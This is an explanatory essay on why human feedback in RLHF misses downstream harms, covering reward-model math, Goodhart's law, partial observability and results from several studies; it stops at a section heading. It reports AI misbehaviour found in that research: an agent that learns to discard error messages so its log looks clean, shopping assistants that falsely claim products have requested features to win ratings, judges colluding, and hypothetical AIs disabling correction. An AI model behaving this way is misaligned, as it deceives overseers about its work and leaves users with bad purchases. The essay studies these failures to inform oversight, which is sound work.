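# Why human feedback can miss an AI's downstream harms, and how the AI can manipulate the humans who oversee it

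## How human feedback trains and supervises AI, and what it takes for granted

Human feedback consists of the ratings, comparisons, corrections and approvals that people give to an AI system's behaviour. Developers of chatbots and coding assistants depend on it because nobody has managed to define a helpful or honest answer in a form that a computer could apply, though people can often recognise one when they read it. So developers show people what a system does and use their judgements to train or supervise it. This approach has two weaknesses. People often judge before the consequences that matter have appeared, and the system they are judging can influence them.

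People judge an AI's behaviour at two stages. During training, an *evaluator* judges outputs, and those judgements are used to change the model. The evaluator may be a paid rater who compares answers or a user who clicks a thumbs-down. Once the system is running, an *overseer* monitors what it does and can approve, correct or stop it. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for one of the models behind ChatGPT, describes software that monitors the model's work inside the company and "pages humans who can stop workloads".

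An overseer who approves a bad action allows only that action, but an evaluator who prefers a bad answer trains the model in a way that affects thousands of later answers no one will check. One person can hold both roles without knowing it. A programmer who accepts or rejects an assistant's edits is overseeing it, and if the developer trains on those decisions, the programmer is also an evaluator. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists interactions with ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex among the training data, subject to users' privacy settings.

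### From a pair of answers to a trained model

The standard way to train a model on people's judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error, guided by a number called the reward, which in RLHF comes from those judgements. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) breaks the method into three steps, which developers repeat. Before the first step, the developer has a model that has learned, from web pages and other text, to continue whatever text it receives. This model can produce many replies to the same question, some good and some dreadful.

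The developer first collects comparisons between replies. Suppose a user asks whether to put all her savings into one fund. The model writes reply A, a confident yes, and reply B, which asks about her debts and explains what she would lose if the fund fell. An evaluator reads both and marks the better one instead of scoring each, because people find choosing easier and calibrate scores poorly.

Next the developer trains a reward model, a separate model that learns to predict such choices. It assigns each reply a number, $R$. The classical link between those numbers and people's choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the notation of *RENEW* (2026), a paper on learning from preferences, slightly simplified, the probability that people prefer A to B is

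$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

If reply A scores 1.5 and reply B scores 0.5, the gap is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

In training, the choices are known and the scores are not, so an algorithm adjusts the scores until the formula's predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices. If three evaluators in four pick A, the best-fitting gap between the scores of A and B is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. For each comparison, the algorithm computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the evaluator's choice. With the gap at 1, the penalty is 0.31 for a vote for A and 1.31 for a vote for B, so the less probable vote moves the scores more.

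The reward model's predictions depend only on the difference between two replies' scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them. No particular score therefore marks a reply as good, and one of two bad replies still wins the comparison. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". Comparisons can also lose the strength of a preference. Casper and colleagues imagine one type of answer that evaluators always value at 1, and a rival type that they value at 10 on the 40% of occasions when they notice its merit and at 0 otherwise. The rival loses 60% of comparisons and ends up with the lower score, although the evaluators value it at 4 on average.

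In the last step, the language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The method is attractive because no person reads these replies, so a limited number of human choices can steer any number of answers. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model because, as Casper and colleagues note, language models often learn to produce nonsense without one. After a while, the developer collects fresh comparisons on the changed model's replies and repeats the process. Newer variants such as direct preference optimisation skip the separate reward model and fit the language model to the comparisons directly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by Nathan Lambert, derives direct preference optimisation from the same Bradley–Terry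 formula.

### Who judges when an AI gives the feedback

Developers no longer rely on this procedure alone. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, RLHF on ordinary chat made up the vast majority of alignment training (training meant to make a model behave as intended) for the company's Claude 4 models. That had been enough for chatbots, but it fell short once the models began to use software tools. Anthropic now also trains on documents about the principles it wants Claude to hold, exemplary answers to hard questions, and a wider range of simulated situations.

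Developers still use human comparisons, though. In its September 2026 report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the November report on their successors, found no meaningful change in the section on training. Google (2026) lists human-preference data among the material used in the later stages of Gemini's training. None of these documents gives the share of the training signal that comes from people, and that share may well be shrinking.

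Much of the rest comes from AI feedback. The idea goes back to *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which Anthropic's researchers had a model compare two answers using a list of principles, then trained a reward model on its choices as they would have on a person's. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a current research project, includes the instructions for such a judge. The AI receives the full text of Claude's constitution (Anthropic's long statement of the values it wants the model to have), a user's prompt and several candidate replies. It must explain in two or three sentences which reply is best by the constitution's principles, then give that reply's number. Anthropic itself has Claude use the constitution to rank possible responses, and can train later models on the rankings.

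People still decide what the AI judge should look for. OpenAI's equivalent of the constitution is the Model Spec. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at OpenAI can propose changes, and a broad group of staff approves the final text. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI also surveyed more than 1,000 people about how models should behave and changed the Spec where their answers differed from it. OpenAI keeps people in this role because, it argues, greater intelligence can replace detailed rules in a field like mathematics, where success has an objective test, but cannot settle which trade-off between values to make.

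Automatic checks still depend on human judgement. A program can run a model's code against a set of tests and reward it for passing, without a human rater, but people wrote the tests and decided to reward passing them. Because this standard applies to every answer, a mistake in it has a wider effect than a mistake in judging a single answer.

The standard does not come wholly from people either. Anthropic asked earlier Claude models for comments on the constitution, and *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors. Their involvement may have improved the text, but it also means that earlier models had some influence on the standard for their successors.

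### Goodhart's law

A reward model is a proxy for a person's approval, and approval is a proxy for what actually benefits people. Under Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops tracking what it was meant to measure once someone optimises for it.

Suppose the approval a reply earns is the sum of its real benefit and the evaluator's error, and that across many replies the two vary independently, in bell curves of the same width. If a reply's approval is 4 points above average, then on average only 2 of those points are benefit. The other 2 are error, perhaps because the evaluator liked the tone or missed a false claim. Approval is still a decent guide here, since such a reply is usually better than most.

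Training shifts the whole range of a model's responses towards whatever raises the score, rather than only selecting among existing responses. Once real improvement becomes hard while sounding confident stays easy, further training mostly makes the model sound more confident. Without naming Goodhart's law, Casper and colleagues argue that reward models learn to reflect approval instead of benefit, and that optimizing hard for an imperfect proxy tends to damage the underlying goal. The penalty for drifting from the original model limits how far this goes, but it doesn't distinguish changes that increase benefit from changes that introduce error.

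Goodhart's law is now a common term among AI practitioners. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers it alongside "reward hacking", which means scoring well without doing what the score was meant to measure. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) includes a section on the risk of "Goodharting" in its account of how the company monitors training.

Approval and benefit differ most for downstream effects, which are consequences that appear only after someone acts on an output, or outside the setting where the evaluator judges it. In the savings example, the evaluator decides in a minute or two, but the user doesn't find out about the fund until the next year.

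### Three premises

Goodhart's law does not make feedback useless. It makes everything depend on how closely the judge's approval follows real benefit when a system is optimising for that approval. The case for caution about human feedback rests on three premises:

1. Feedback aligns a system with what people want only if the judge can tell good behaviour from bad.
2. It does so only if the judge's standard is independent of the system.
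3. Either condition can fail without anyone noticing.

People can often recognise good work that they couldn't produce themselves. Most can tell a funny joke from a flat one, for example, even if they couldn't write a funny one. RLHF relies on this ability when it works. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) still count it as a strong assumption that raters recognise good performance. In their example, an evaluator wants to reward a system's statements only when they are true, but the system's abilities are so far beyond his own that he cannot tell which ones are. The same problem arises with simpler systems when the evaluator sees only part of what the system did or caused, which researchers call partial observability. In a 2023 survey, Casper and colleagues sorted RLHF's flaws into problems that better practice could fix and problems that no version of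 RLHF could fully remove. They thought partial observability was fixable, but they counted people's poor judgement of hard tasks and a system's ability to mislead them among the fundamental limits.

The mathematics of human feedback implicitly assumes that the examples people judge do not change them. Casper and colleagues write feedback as a function of the example, random noise, and a human whose desires fit a fixed reward function, with no term for the example's effect on the human. They acknowledge that this simple version departs from reality in several ways. The Bradley–Terry formula likewise includes the scores of two replies but no term for a change in the reader. Yet *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the optimised model can change later comparisons, which then train the next version.

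Requiring that the system never affected the evaluator would be too strict. People's standards always come from somewhere, and an evaluator who has learned some medicine from a chatbot may judge medical answers better for it. The independence condition should instead exclude influence that wins approval by bypassing the evaluator's reasoning, and allow reasons that the evaluator can inspect and reject. That line is hard to draw, and some researchers doubt that human judgement can maintain it at all. They treat the mind as something like an insecure computer system, open to attack.

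The savings example can go wrong in three ways. A *mistaken* evaluator prefers the confident yes because he knows little about investing. A *deceived* evaluator prefers it because the reply cites a record of steady returns that the model made up. The third evaluator is a user who rates the replies she receives, and her *values have changed*. She believes nothing false and knows the risks, but months of conversation with the assistant have left her caring more about quick gains than she used to, and the confident reply really is better by the standard she now holds. If all three are shown all the facts, the mistaken and deceived evaluators will take back their verdicts, but she will keep hers.

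Human mistakes and deception by the model also affect training differently. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many comparisons, though shared misconceptions do not. Errors that a model induces in its evaluators all push them towards approving its output. If replies with invented figures win more comparisons, training makes invented figures more common, whether or not the model intends to deceive.

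These failures would go unnoticed mainly because developers test the system with the same kind of human judgment that trained it. Casper and colleagues point out that the usual way to test a reward model is to train a language model on it and have people judge the outcome. Training and testing then both depend on human approval, so a mistake in people's judgment affects both. An evaluator who believed the made-up returns during training will believe them in the test, and the scores will go up. Disagreement between evaluators might serve as a warning, but the usual methods treat it as noise. In the studies that Casper and colleagues cite, agreement among raters or between raters and researchers ranged from 63% to 77%. A rater who looked up the fund's record and voted against the majority looks the same in the data as one who clicked carelessly. The user whose values have changed will also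 sincerely report that the assistant is getting better.

The obvious response is to combine several safeguards, but how much this helps depends on how independently they fail. Dung and Mai give the example of ten safeguards, each with a one-in-ten chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail at once is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, it is still one in ten. AI feedback is less independent of RLHF than one might hope. Of the seven ways of failing that Dung and Mai examine, in an analysis they call exploratory, they attribute five to both RLHF and AI feedback. They attribute a sixth to AI feedback alone, because the judging model might collude with the model it judges.

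## What evaluators cannot see when they give feedback

Adding raters, or using more careful ones, doesn't help them penalize a harm that none of them can see. The reason they can't see it matters, because a developer who waits longer before asking for feedback will catch harms that appear late, but not harms that nobody can trace to the system.

### How a harm escapes the judge

Some harms appear only after evaluators give feedback. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs that it could distort its users' beliefs, values or actions. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted for them and later regretted it, writing "It wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". A rating collected when the draft appeared would have missed their regret.

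In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how people's early ratings of a chatbot differ from their later ones. Eight people used a browser extension that asked for ratings after a chatbot conversation, then asked again when it detected a related event, such as a booking confirmation in the user's email. Two weeks produced 182 conversations and 71 second ratings. Participants who changed their trust rating mostly lowered it, citing reasons such as having checked the advice against other sources. The evidence is weak, because the extension asked about six qualities and one result as strong as the one for trust (p = 0.045) could easily turn up by chance. Still, a drop in trust is what we would expect if early ratings were too favorable.

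Other harms already exist when evaluators give feedback, but the evaluators can't see them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball and evaluators judged it from video. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed on screen to be holding it, and the evaluators approved. Asking them again a year later would not have helped, because they would have had the same video.

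A harm can also build up over many replies, none of which looks wrong on its own. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and plausible. Over many sessions, though, the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and offers more of them, until the user finds it hard to consider alternatives. An evaluator who reads only one of these replies has no reason to reject it. Evaluators can also miss real harms because they are rare. Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of distorting the user's picture of reality in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Even at one in a thousand, an evaluator who reads 500 conversations has a 60% chance of seeing none of these cases.

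Feedback also leaves out people who are affected by a conversation but take no part in it. In some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, Claude judged a person the user had described, using labels such as "toxic" or "narcissistic", and told the user what to do about the relationship. Only the user can rate the response, even though the partner may lose the relationship because of a one-sided account.

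Finally, evaluators may see a harm without knowing its cause. Li, Jiang and Liu point out that if a user becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed, or she may have turned to it because she was already isolated, or both. Sharma and colleagues faced the same problem with Anthropic's data. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with a moderate or severe risk seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, about when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers did not attribute the rise to the new models. Different kinds of people may have started leaving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more.

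### What a delay costs

When harm takes time to appear, many harmful decisions can be made before anyone notices. For example, a hypothetical system makes 10,000 decisions a day about which patients need an early follow-up appointment. One decision in 200 causes harm, and the harm takes 90 days to show. The system therefore makes 50 harmful decisions a day, or 4,500 (50 × 90) before anyone sees the first consequence, and evaluators may have approved all of them.

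The first consequence isn't much of a warning either, because patients also come to harm for other reasons. Suppose that 5% of them would have had a bad outcome anyway and that the system lifts the rate to 5.5% (the extra half point is the one in 200). To tell those rates apart, the developer has to compare patients whom the system handled with similar patients whom it didn't. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of cases that each group needs:

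$$n = \frac{16 \times \text{variance}}{\text{difference}^2}$$

A study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. For a yes-or-no outcome with a 5% rate, the variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The difference is 0.005, so $n$ is about 30,400 cases per group. Detecting a harm half as large would take four times as many.

A system that handles 10,000 cases a day can supply the 60,000 needed for both groups in six days, so sample size is not a great obstacle if someone set aside a comparison group at the start. A clinic that makes 100 such decisions a day would need 600 days to fill both groups, and another 90 days for the last outcomes to appear.

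Averages can make the harm even harder to see. Suppose the whole harm falls on one patient in ten, whose risk doubles from 5% to 10%. The overall rate is still 5.5%, and a developer who looks only at the total still needs about 30,000 cases per group to detect the harm. A developer who knew which tenth to look at would need a few hundred. Developers usually don't know, and Li, Jiang and Liu warn that a badly designed search through subgroups produces unreliable findings.

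### Scoring what the evaluator thinks happened

All of this assumes that the harm eventually comes to light. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what RLHF does when evaluators never see part of what happened, however long they take to give feedback.

In the model, the system acts and produces a sequence of events, $s$. The evaluator sees only an observation of it, $o$, for instance a log file. Several different sequences can leave the same log, so he forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$, which gives a probability to each sequence that might lie behind it. He then scores the belief. If $G(s)$ is the true return of a sequence, meaning how good it really is by his own values, then the score he gives is the observed return:

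$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o)\, G(s')$$

The observed return is the average true return of everything the evaluator thinks may have happened, weighted by how likely he thinks it is. When he compares two logs, his choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with observed returns as the scores. He is a much better judge than any real evaluator, because his values are fixed and his only inconsistency is random noise. Lang and colleagues chose this optimistic model deliberately, and they expect the problems to be at least as bad with real evaluators.

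An agent's *policy* $\pi$ is its rule for choosing actions. Let $J(\pi)$ be the policy's average true return and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ its average observed return. Standard RLHF assumes the evaluator saw everything. Given unlimited comparisons, it therefore selects the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$, provided that the same events always produce the same observation. More data doesn't help, because it only improves the estimate of observed return.

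Lang and colleagues split the evaluator's mistakes into two kinds. The overestimation error $\bar{E}^+$ is the average amount by which he scores a policy's results too high, counting cases where he scores them too low as zero. The underestimation error $\bar{E}^-$ does the same for scores that are too low. These give precise meanings to two ways in which a policy can go wrong compared with a better one:

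- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if the evaluator overestimates it more and its observed return is higher.
- A policy shows *overjustification* if the evaluator underestimates it less and its true return is lower.

Neither deceptive inflation nor overjustification requires intent. Deceptive inflation covers any agent that gains approval by leaving the evaluator with an overly favorable picture. Overjustification is stranger because the evaluator ends up better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could report on the past week in 15 minutes and spend the rest planning, but uses the whole hour to prove how much work got done, so the adviser learns more about the past week but gives no advice about the next.

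The main theorem in "When Your AIs Deceive You" applies when the same events always produce the same observation. In that case, if RLHF picks a policy that looks best to evaluators but is worse than the truly best policy, the policy it picks must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof is short. By definition,

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi)$$

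The policy that RLHF picks has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ but a lower $J$ than the best policy, so the evaluator must overestimate it more than the best policy, underestimate it less, or both. Greater overestimation together with a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with a lower $J$ is called overjustification.

### An agent that hides its error messages

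Lang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent that installs software. It must install a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point to the evaluator, and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. Installing CUDA adds 10 points, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The evaluator judges from the log. The agent can stop after the driver, try CUDA with ordinary logging, or try CUDA with an instruction that discards error messages. If the CUDA installation works, the log shows a success either way. If it fails and the agent has discarded the errors, the log shows nothing after the driver, just as if the agent had stopped there. The evaluator dislikes this trick, so he values a hidden failure $r$ points lower than an open one.

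Let $q$ be his suspicion, the probability he gives to a hidden failure when the log ends after the driver. Stopping is worth 1 point and a hidden failure is worth $1 - 5 - r$, so he scores such a log at $1 - q(5 + r)$. An open failure scores $1 - 5 = -4$. Hiding a failure therefore earns more than admitting it whenever

$$q < \frac{5}{5 + r}$$

With $r = 1$, the AI does better by being honest only if the evaluator is more than five sixths (about 83%) sure of a cover-up. If CUDA installs half the time and the evaluator's suspicion is 50%, the averages are as follows.

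| What the agent does | True return | Observed return |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and discards any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

The best policy is to try installing CUDA and log any errors, but RLHF produces an agent that discards them. The evaluator overestimates that agent by 1.5 points on average, so this is a case of deceptive inflation. When Lang and colleagues ran the training in simulation, the agent switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly at the predicted threshold.

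More suspicion would solve the problem here, but not when CUDA is unlikely to install. Suppose the chance of success is 10% and the evaluator's suspicion is 90%. The best policy is to stop after installing the driver, which earns 1 point. But the evaluator suspects a cover-up when a log ends there, and scores it at −4.4. Trying CUDA and discarding the errors has an observed return of about −2.9, while trying it openly has −2.5, so RLHF selects the agent that openly attempts an installation that will usually fail. This is called overjustification, and it happens because the error message from a failed attempt shows the evaluator that the agent hid nothing. When the chance of success is above zero and below one third, no level of suspicion leads standard RLHF to the right choice.

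The theorem has limits. It doesn't give the size of the loss, which is only half a point in the first case and 3.5 in the second. It doesn't apply when the policy that looks best is also the best, which may be true of much ordinary work. An evaluator who knew exactly how the agent behaves and what its actions lead to could judge it correctly without seeing any log, though Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic.

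### Correcting for the evaluator's view

Developers can't always fix this problem by modeling what the evaluator believes instead of assuming he sees everything. Lang and colleagues found that even a developer who knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly can sometimes narrow his values down only to a set of different value systems that would all lead to the same choices. They call this set an *ambiguity*.

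In the CUDA case, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to discard errors, so we can infer from the evaluator's choices only the average value he puts on the two outcomes. A reward function that gives a huge value to success with errors discarded, and a correspondingly low value to ordinary success, fits his choices perfectly but would train the agent to discard errors. The corrected method found the best policy in three of four simulated settings where standard RLHF went wrong, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the setting in the table above.

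In practice, no human evaluator holds a probability for every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of *features*, general properties such as "the hand has grasped the ball". If the developer knows that an evaluator believed the ball was in the hand, the developer can attribute his approval to grasping instead of to whatever the hand really did. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs about what he can observe cover, in a mathematical sense, every combination of features that can occur. They also show that the developer's model needn't match the evaluator's beliefs exactly, as long as it can represent them. They suggest extracting such a model from a large AI model, but this proposal is preliminary and they haven't tested it.

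Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the theorem as an inequality. A worse policy can look best only if the evaluator's errors favour it by at least as much as it falls short. In the table, the errors favour it by 1.5 and it falls short by 0.5. In the paper's training runs, small language models rewarded on the basis of a partial view learned to break rules outside that view.

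Lang and colleagues left out the possibility that an AI may control what people see, though they mention an AI that manages someone's assets and falsely tells the owner that the assets are growing. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies an assistant that can influence what a person observes and shares her goals. Even then, the assistant can have reason to interfere, for example to pass on information that only it has, even though doing so destroys other useful information. It can also have reason to interfere to learn what the person prefers, but that incentive disappears if she can tell it directly. Interference alone therefore doesn't prove that a system's goals are bad, which makes it harder to use as a warning sign.

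Hidden actions also differ from outcomes that nobody has seen yet. *RLHS* (2025) deals with a user who mispredicts the consequences of a chatbot's advice, and it criticises Lang and colleagues for counting only the benefit the user gets during the interaction. A full log would solve the problem for the evaluator in the CUDA example, but the evaluator of the savings advice could read every word of the reply and still not know how the fund would do.

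### When later evidence can put things right

If evidence of harm eventually arrives, a developer could let the system make its mistakes, watch the results and retrain. Paul Christiano, who once ran OpenAI's work on aligning language models, set out the conditions under which this works in *Low-stakes alignment* (2021). He calls a situation *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that what matters is average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. This requires, among other things, that no AI system can quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people.

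Christiano makes this precise with three quantities. Let $\rho$ be the most that a single decision can cost, $T$ the total number of decisions, and $k$ the delay, counted in decisions, between the latest data the system has trained on and the decision it is making now. The goal is for the system's total loss, compared with a perfectly aligned one, to stay within a constant multiple of

$$\rho k \sqrt{T}$$

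The total grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the limit on the average loss per decision shrinks, halving when the number of decisions quadruples. But the limit also grows in proportion to $k$. If the invented medical system could learn each night from that day's decisions, $k$ would be about 10,000. If it has to wait 90 days for outcomes, $k$ is more than 900,000, and the limit is about ninety times as large.

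Christiano's own $k$ covers only the time needed for retraining. His argument starts from a developer who can calculate the exact value of each decision. He concedes that this is impossible, partly because some decisions depend on facts that bring no feedback until years later, so he settles for a system that does as well as an aligned one in expectation, given what people know at the time. That standard is reasonable, but someone still has to forecast each decision's effects. The low-stakes setting removes the fear of a sudden disaster but does not make that forecast easier.

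One commenter on the post has since concluded that existing techniques are enough to consider the low-stakes problem solved. That seems right for many ordinary mistakes. If a travel assistant recommends noisy hotels, the harm is small and easy to see and trace. Guests sleep badly, complain within weeks and name the hotel, and the developer can then retrain the assistant.

Retraining works less well once any of those conditions fails. If the harm never becomes visible, further training can make matters worse. In the CUDA example, the agent learned to discard errors even though feedback was unlimited. If the harm can't be traced, the developer doesn't know what to correct. And if it takes long enough to appear, the model responsible may already have been replaced. Anthropic's reports on Claude Fable 5.1 and its successor were only about two months apart, so a harm with a 90-day delay would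 have surfaced after the successor's report came out. Outcome data from the older model would still be useful, but only to the extent that the new one makes the same mistakes.

Whether stakes count as low also depends on whose point of view you take. Christiano weighs the damage done before retraining against the total value at stake. By that measure, the 4,500 harmful decisions could count as small if the medical system goes on to handle millions of cases well, but those later successes don't make up for the harm to the patients affected.

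In a high-stakes setting, one decision or a handful can do damage that no retraining will undo. An agent might delete a company's only backup or, in the extreme case, an AI might disable the means by which people correct it. Evaluators see the evidence only when the damage happens, so their feedback comes too late to change the decision, and safety depends on stopping the action beforehand. Christiano treats "handling catastrophes" as the other half of the alignment problem and wrote that he didn't quite know how to formulate it.

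He also warns that "low-stakes" does not mean "safe". In a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in small pieces over thousands of days, every decision could be low-stakes, and things could still "deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces", each of which people fail to understand.

### Easily measured goals

Christiano described that kind of decline two years earlier, in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argues that trial and error works on any goal that one can measure quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is harder to use for helping Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether he reached the right answer. Similarly, it is easier to measure whether a person feels less uncertain than whether they have learned something, and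 easier to measure reported crime than actual crime.

People already find measurable goals easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure. Christiano argues that machine learning will widen this gap because it can search through vast numbers of strategies for whatever raises the measured score. This goes further than Goodhart's law, which concerns a single measure that stops tracking its target. In his account, measurable goals crowd out the others as people's reasoning about the future they want loses influence to methods refined by trial and error.

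For a while, people notice the failures and fix the measures. Eventually this becomes too complicated for them, and they leave it to trial and error too. By then, police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them, and investors surround themselves with advisers who make them believe their money is having an effect. There may never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people really do get richer for some time and the system is good at appearing to prosper.

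There is some small-scale evidence for the mechanism. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting their beliefs, values or actions. It is easier to count these ratings than to measure whether people are still acting on their own values. In a separate test on artificial prompts, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes preferred the riskier reply. Neither result shows harm to society as a whole, and Sharma and colleagues allow that some people may want to defer to an assistant.

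*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, questions whether the scenario is likely enough to worry about, though it calls none of its objections decisive. The main disagreement is over whether machine learning favours measurable goals much more strongly than human institutions already do. Companies chased quarterly profits long before AI, and Christiano, who wrote the original essay, grants that in the short term the change wouldn't look very different from corporate lobbying. There would be much less to fear if AI systems became as good at helping users think as they are at persuading them. But a developer would need to measure whether an assistant had achieved this, and the obvious way is to ask the users, who may have been persuaded rather than helped.

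## What models learn when judged before the outcome is known

A researcher can fairly easily find out whether a shopping assistant has helped its users or only persuaded them, by recording how satisfied customers are when the chat ends and then checking what they bought. A group at Princeton University did both in *RLHS*. As training went on, their assistants earned better ratings but led to worse purchases.

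### Two values for the same answer

One of the group's customers needs a television with 8K resolution. The shop has three televisions, none of them 8K. Only the assistant has the full list of features, so the customer asks it.

The group score what she ends up with, which they call her true utility, by a fixed rule:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying something that fails her requirement scores −1.
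- Buying something that meets it scores the cheapest suitable price divided by the price she paid.

In another of the paper's scenarios, two TVs are listed as 8K, at $1,438 and $1,860, so a customer who picks the more expensive one scores 1,438 ÷ 1,860, or 0.77. In the shop with no 8K TV, her best option is to leave, which scores 0.

She rates the assistant at the end of the chat, before any television has arrived, so her rating depends on what she expects. The utility she expects is the *foresight value* of the conversation. The *hindsight value* replaces her expectations with a forecast that the conversation can't influence. Slightly simplified, the two are

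$$V_{\text{fore}} = \sum_s b(s)\,U(s,a) \qquad\qquad V_{\text{hind}} = \sum_s P(s)\,U(s,a)$$

Here $s$ is a possible state of the world (the set has 8K or it doesn't), $a$ is what she does after the chat, and $U$ is the resulting utility. She assigns $s$ the probability $b(s)$ after the chat, and $P(s)$ is the probability from a source outside the chat, such as the feature list or a simulation.

Suppose the assistant falsely tells her that one set has 8K. She is 95% sure that the claim is true, and she buys the set. The foresight value is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90. Given the feature list, the probability that the set has 8K is zero, so the hindsight value is −1. If the assistant admits that nothing suits her, she leaves and both values are 0. Feedback at the end of the chat therefore rates the false claim 0.9 higher than the honest answer, while feedback on the outcome rates it 1 lower.

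An answer can raise the hindsight value only by changing $a$, which means leading the customer to a better choice. It can raise the foresight value either that way or by changing $b$, and making her more optimistic is often easier than finding her a better television. The false claim is a case of deceptive inflation, except that the customer is harmed after the chat, when she acts on the claim.

### Training on first impressions

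The group had a larger language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, play both the customer and the judge, because a study with real customers would have required them to buy thousands of televisions. In each of three settings (a shop, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses), the judge compared pairs of conversations and picked the more satisfying one. The group trained two small Llama models on 10,000 of these choices per setting.

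In the shop, satisfaction with one of the assistants rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while average true utility fell to −0.71. No purchase scores below −1, so at least 71 in every 100 customers must have bought something that lacked the feature they asked for. Satisfaction and utility also diverged in the other two settings. Direct preference optimisation lowered utility somewhat less than reinforcement learning did (to −0.51), perhaps because it learns from a fixed set of comparisons instead of writing new replies and learning from their scores.

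The set-up makes this result easy to get, because the customer has no other source of information and the judge never learns what happened. The result doesn't show exactly what the model learned. It might have lost track of the products or stopped reporting them accurately.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this on 3,600 scenarios, split equally among cases where the cheapest product had the requested feature, lacked it, or had no entry for it. Before training, Llama 3 8B claimed the feature was there in 87.5% of the cases where it was present, 11.8% of those where it was absent, and 20.9% of those where the data had no entry. After training on immediate satisfaction, these figures rose to 97.8%, 67.9% and 84.5%. As a result, the share of its claims supported by the product data fell from 73% to 39%, barely better than the 33% a customer would get by ignoring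 the assistant.

The researchers also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the products and recorded the probability it gave each answer. These probabilities showed that it could still largely tell which features the products had. But the link between the probabilities and its claims to customers had weakened, so giving such an assistant better product data would not solve the problem.

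Real people were misled too. In *RLHS*, 200 participants each shopped once, half of them with an assistant trained on first impressions. That half rated the assistant 3.74 out of 5 on average, but the average fell to 2.65 after they learned whether their purchase met their requirement. The regret rate, which counts buyers who chose to return the item, was 64%. First ratings had no significant correlation with true utility. The study used only ten scenarios and nobody lost money, but participants with real money at stake would probably not have been happier with a product that didn't meet their requirement.

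The shop-trained model also got worse at some tasks outside shopping. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can spot made-up statements, its accuracy fell from 0.57 to 0.50 on question answering and from 0.58 to 0.51 on summaries, but barely changed on dialogue.

### Three minutes to check an answer

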